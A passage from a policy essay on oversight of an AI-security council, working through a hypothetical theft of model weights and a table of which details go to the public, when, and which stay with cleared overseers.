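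The Super Intelligence Force already has an expiry date, but this has not made it open. An expiry date helps only if a public review comes out several months earlier and legislators have to vote. It should apply to the council's powers but not to investigations already under way, or a government could escape an awkward inquiry by waiting for it to expire.

Of the four, published counts would be the easiest to start with, and paired reports would probably make the most difference. None of the four would work for long if officials could dismiss the person who checks them.

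### A worked example: stolen model weights

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that someone copied the weights of its best model in February. The thief used a contractor's account and a flaw in backup software that many companies use. The developer closes the account that day, and the software's maker releases a patch on 20 March. An NSA source had reported the theft on 10 February, but officials took 20 days to agree on a tear-line, which reached the developer on 2 March.

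| Information in the full report | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The theft, the developer's name and the model | The public, at once | Customers and other developers need to protect themselves |
| What the model can do if someone removes its safeguards | The public, at once, in general terms | Hospitals, banks and others can prepare for attacks |
| How the thief got in, including the software flaw | The public, after repair | Earlier publication would help other attackers |
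| Alerts that the developer missed | The public, after repair | Others can learn from the mistakes and judge whether the developer was careless |
| The government's slow warning, without dates | The public, after repair | Voters should know that officials were late |
| The source and the date of the first report | Cleared overseers only | The date could help a foreign service work out who talked |
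| The location of the stolen copy and any plan to disable it | Cleared overseers only | The thief would move the copy |
| Employees under suspicion | Cleared overseers only, unless prosecutors bring charges | Most may be innocent |

The date of 10 February is the hardest item because it proves how long officials delayed, but only a few people in the foreign service may have known about the theft by then. The public report can say that the warning came too late and that the agencies have changed their procedure. The intelligence committees and the inspectors general would see the date, and they could object if "too late" understated what had happened.

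"At once" may also need an exception. If investigators are still watching the thief, an announcement on 1 March could end the best chance of finding the stolen copy. The securities rule on cyber incidents lets the attorney general delay a company's disclosure for up to 30 days, with limited extensions, if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A similar rule could cover stolen weights, but it should require the attorney general to tell the overseers on the same day. Customers and other developers could still receive a private warning about the backup software without learning whose weights were stolen.

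Some users will not have installed the patch by 20 March, so the council could delay publishing the account of the flaw until most large users have installed it, or for 90 days at most. The account would leave out instructions that would help someone exploit the flaw. The council should still disclose the missed alerts and the slow warning on 20 March, even if the developer and the NSA would both prefer to wait.
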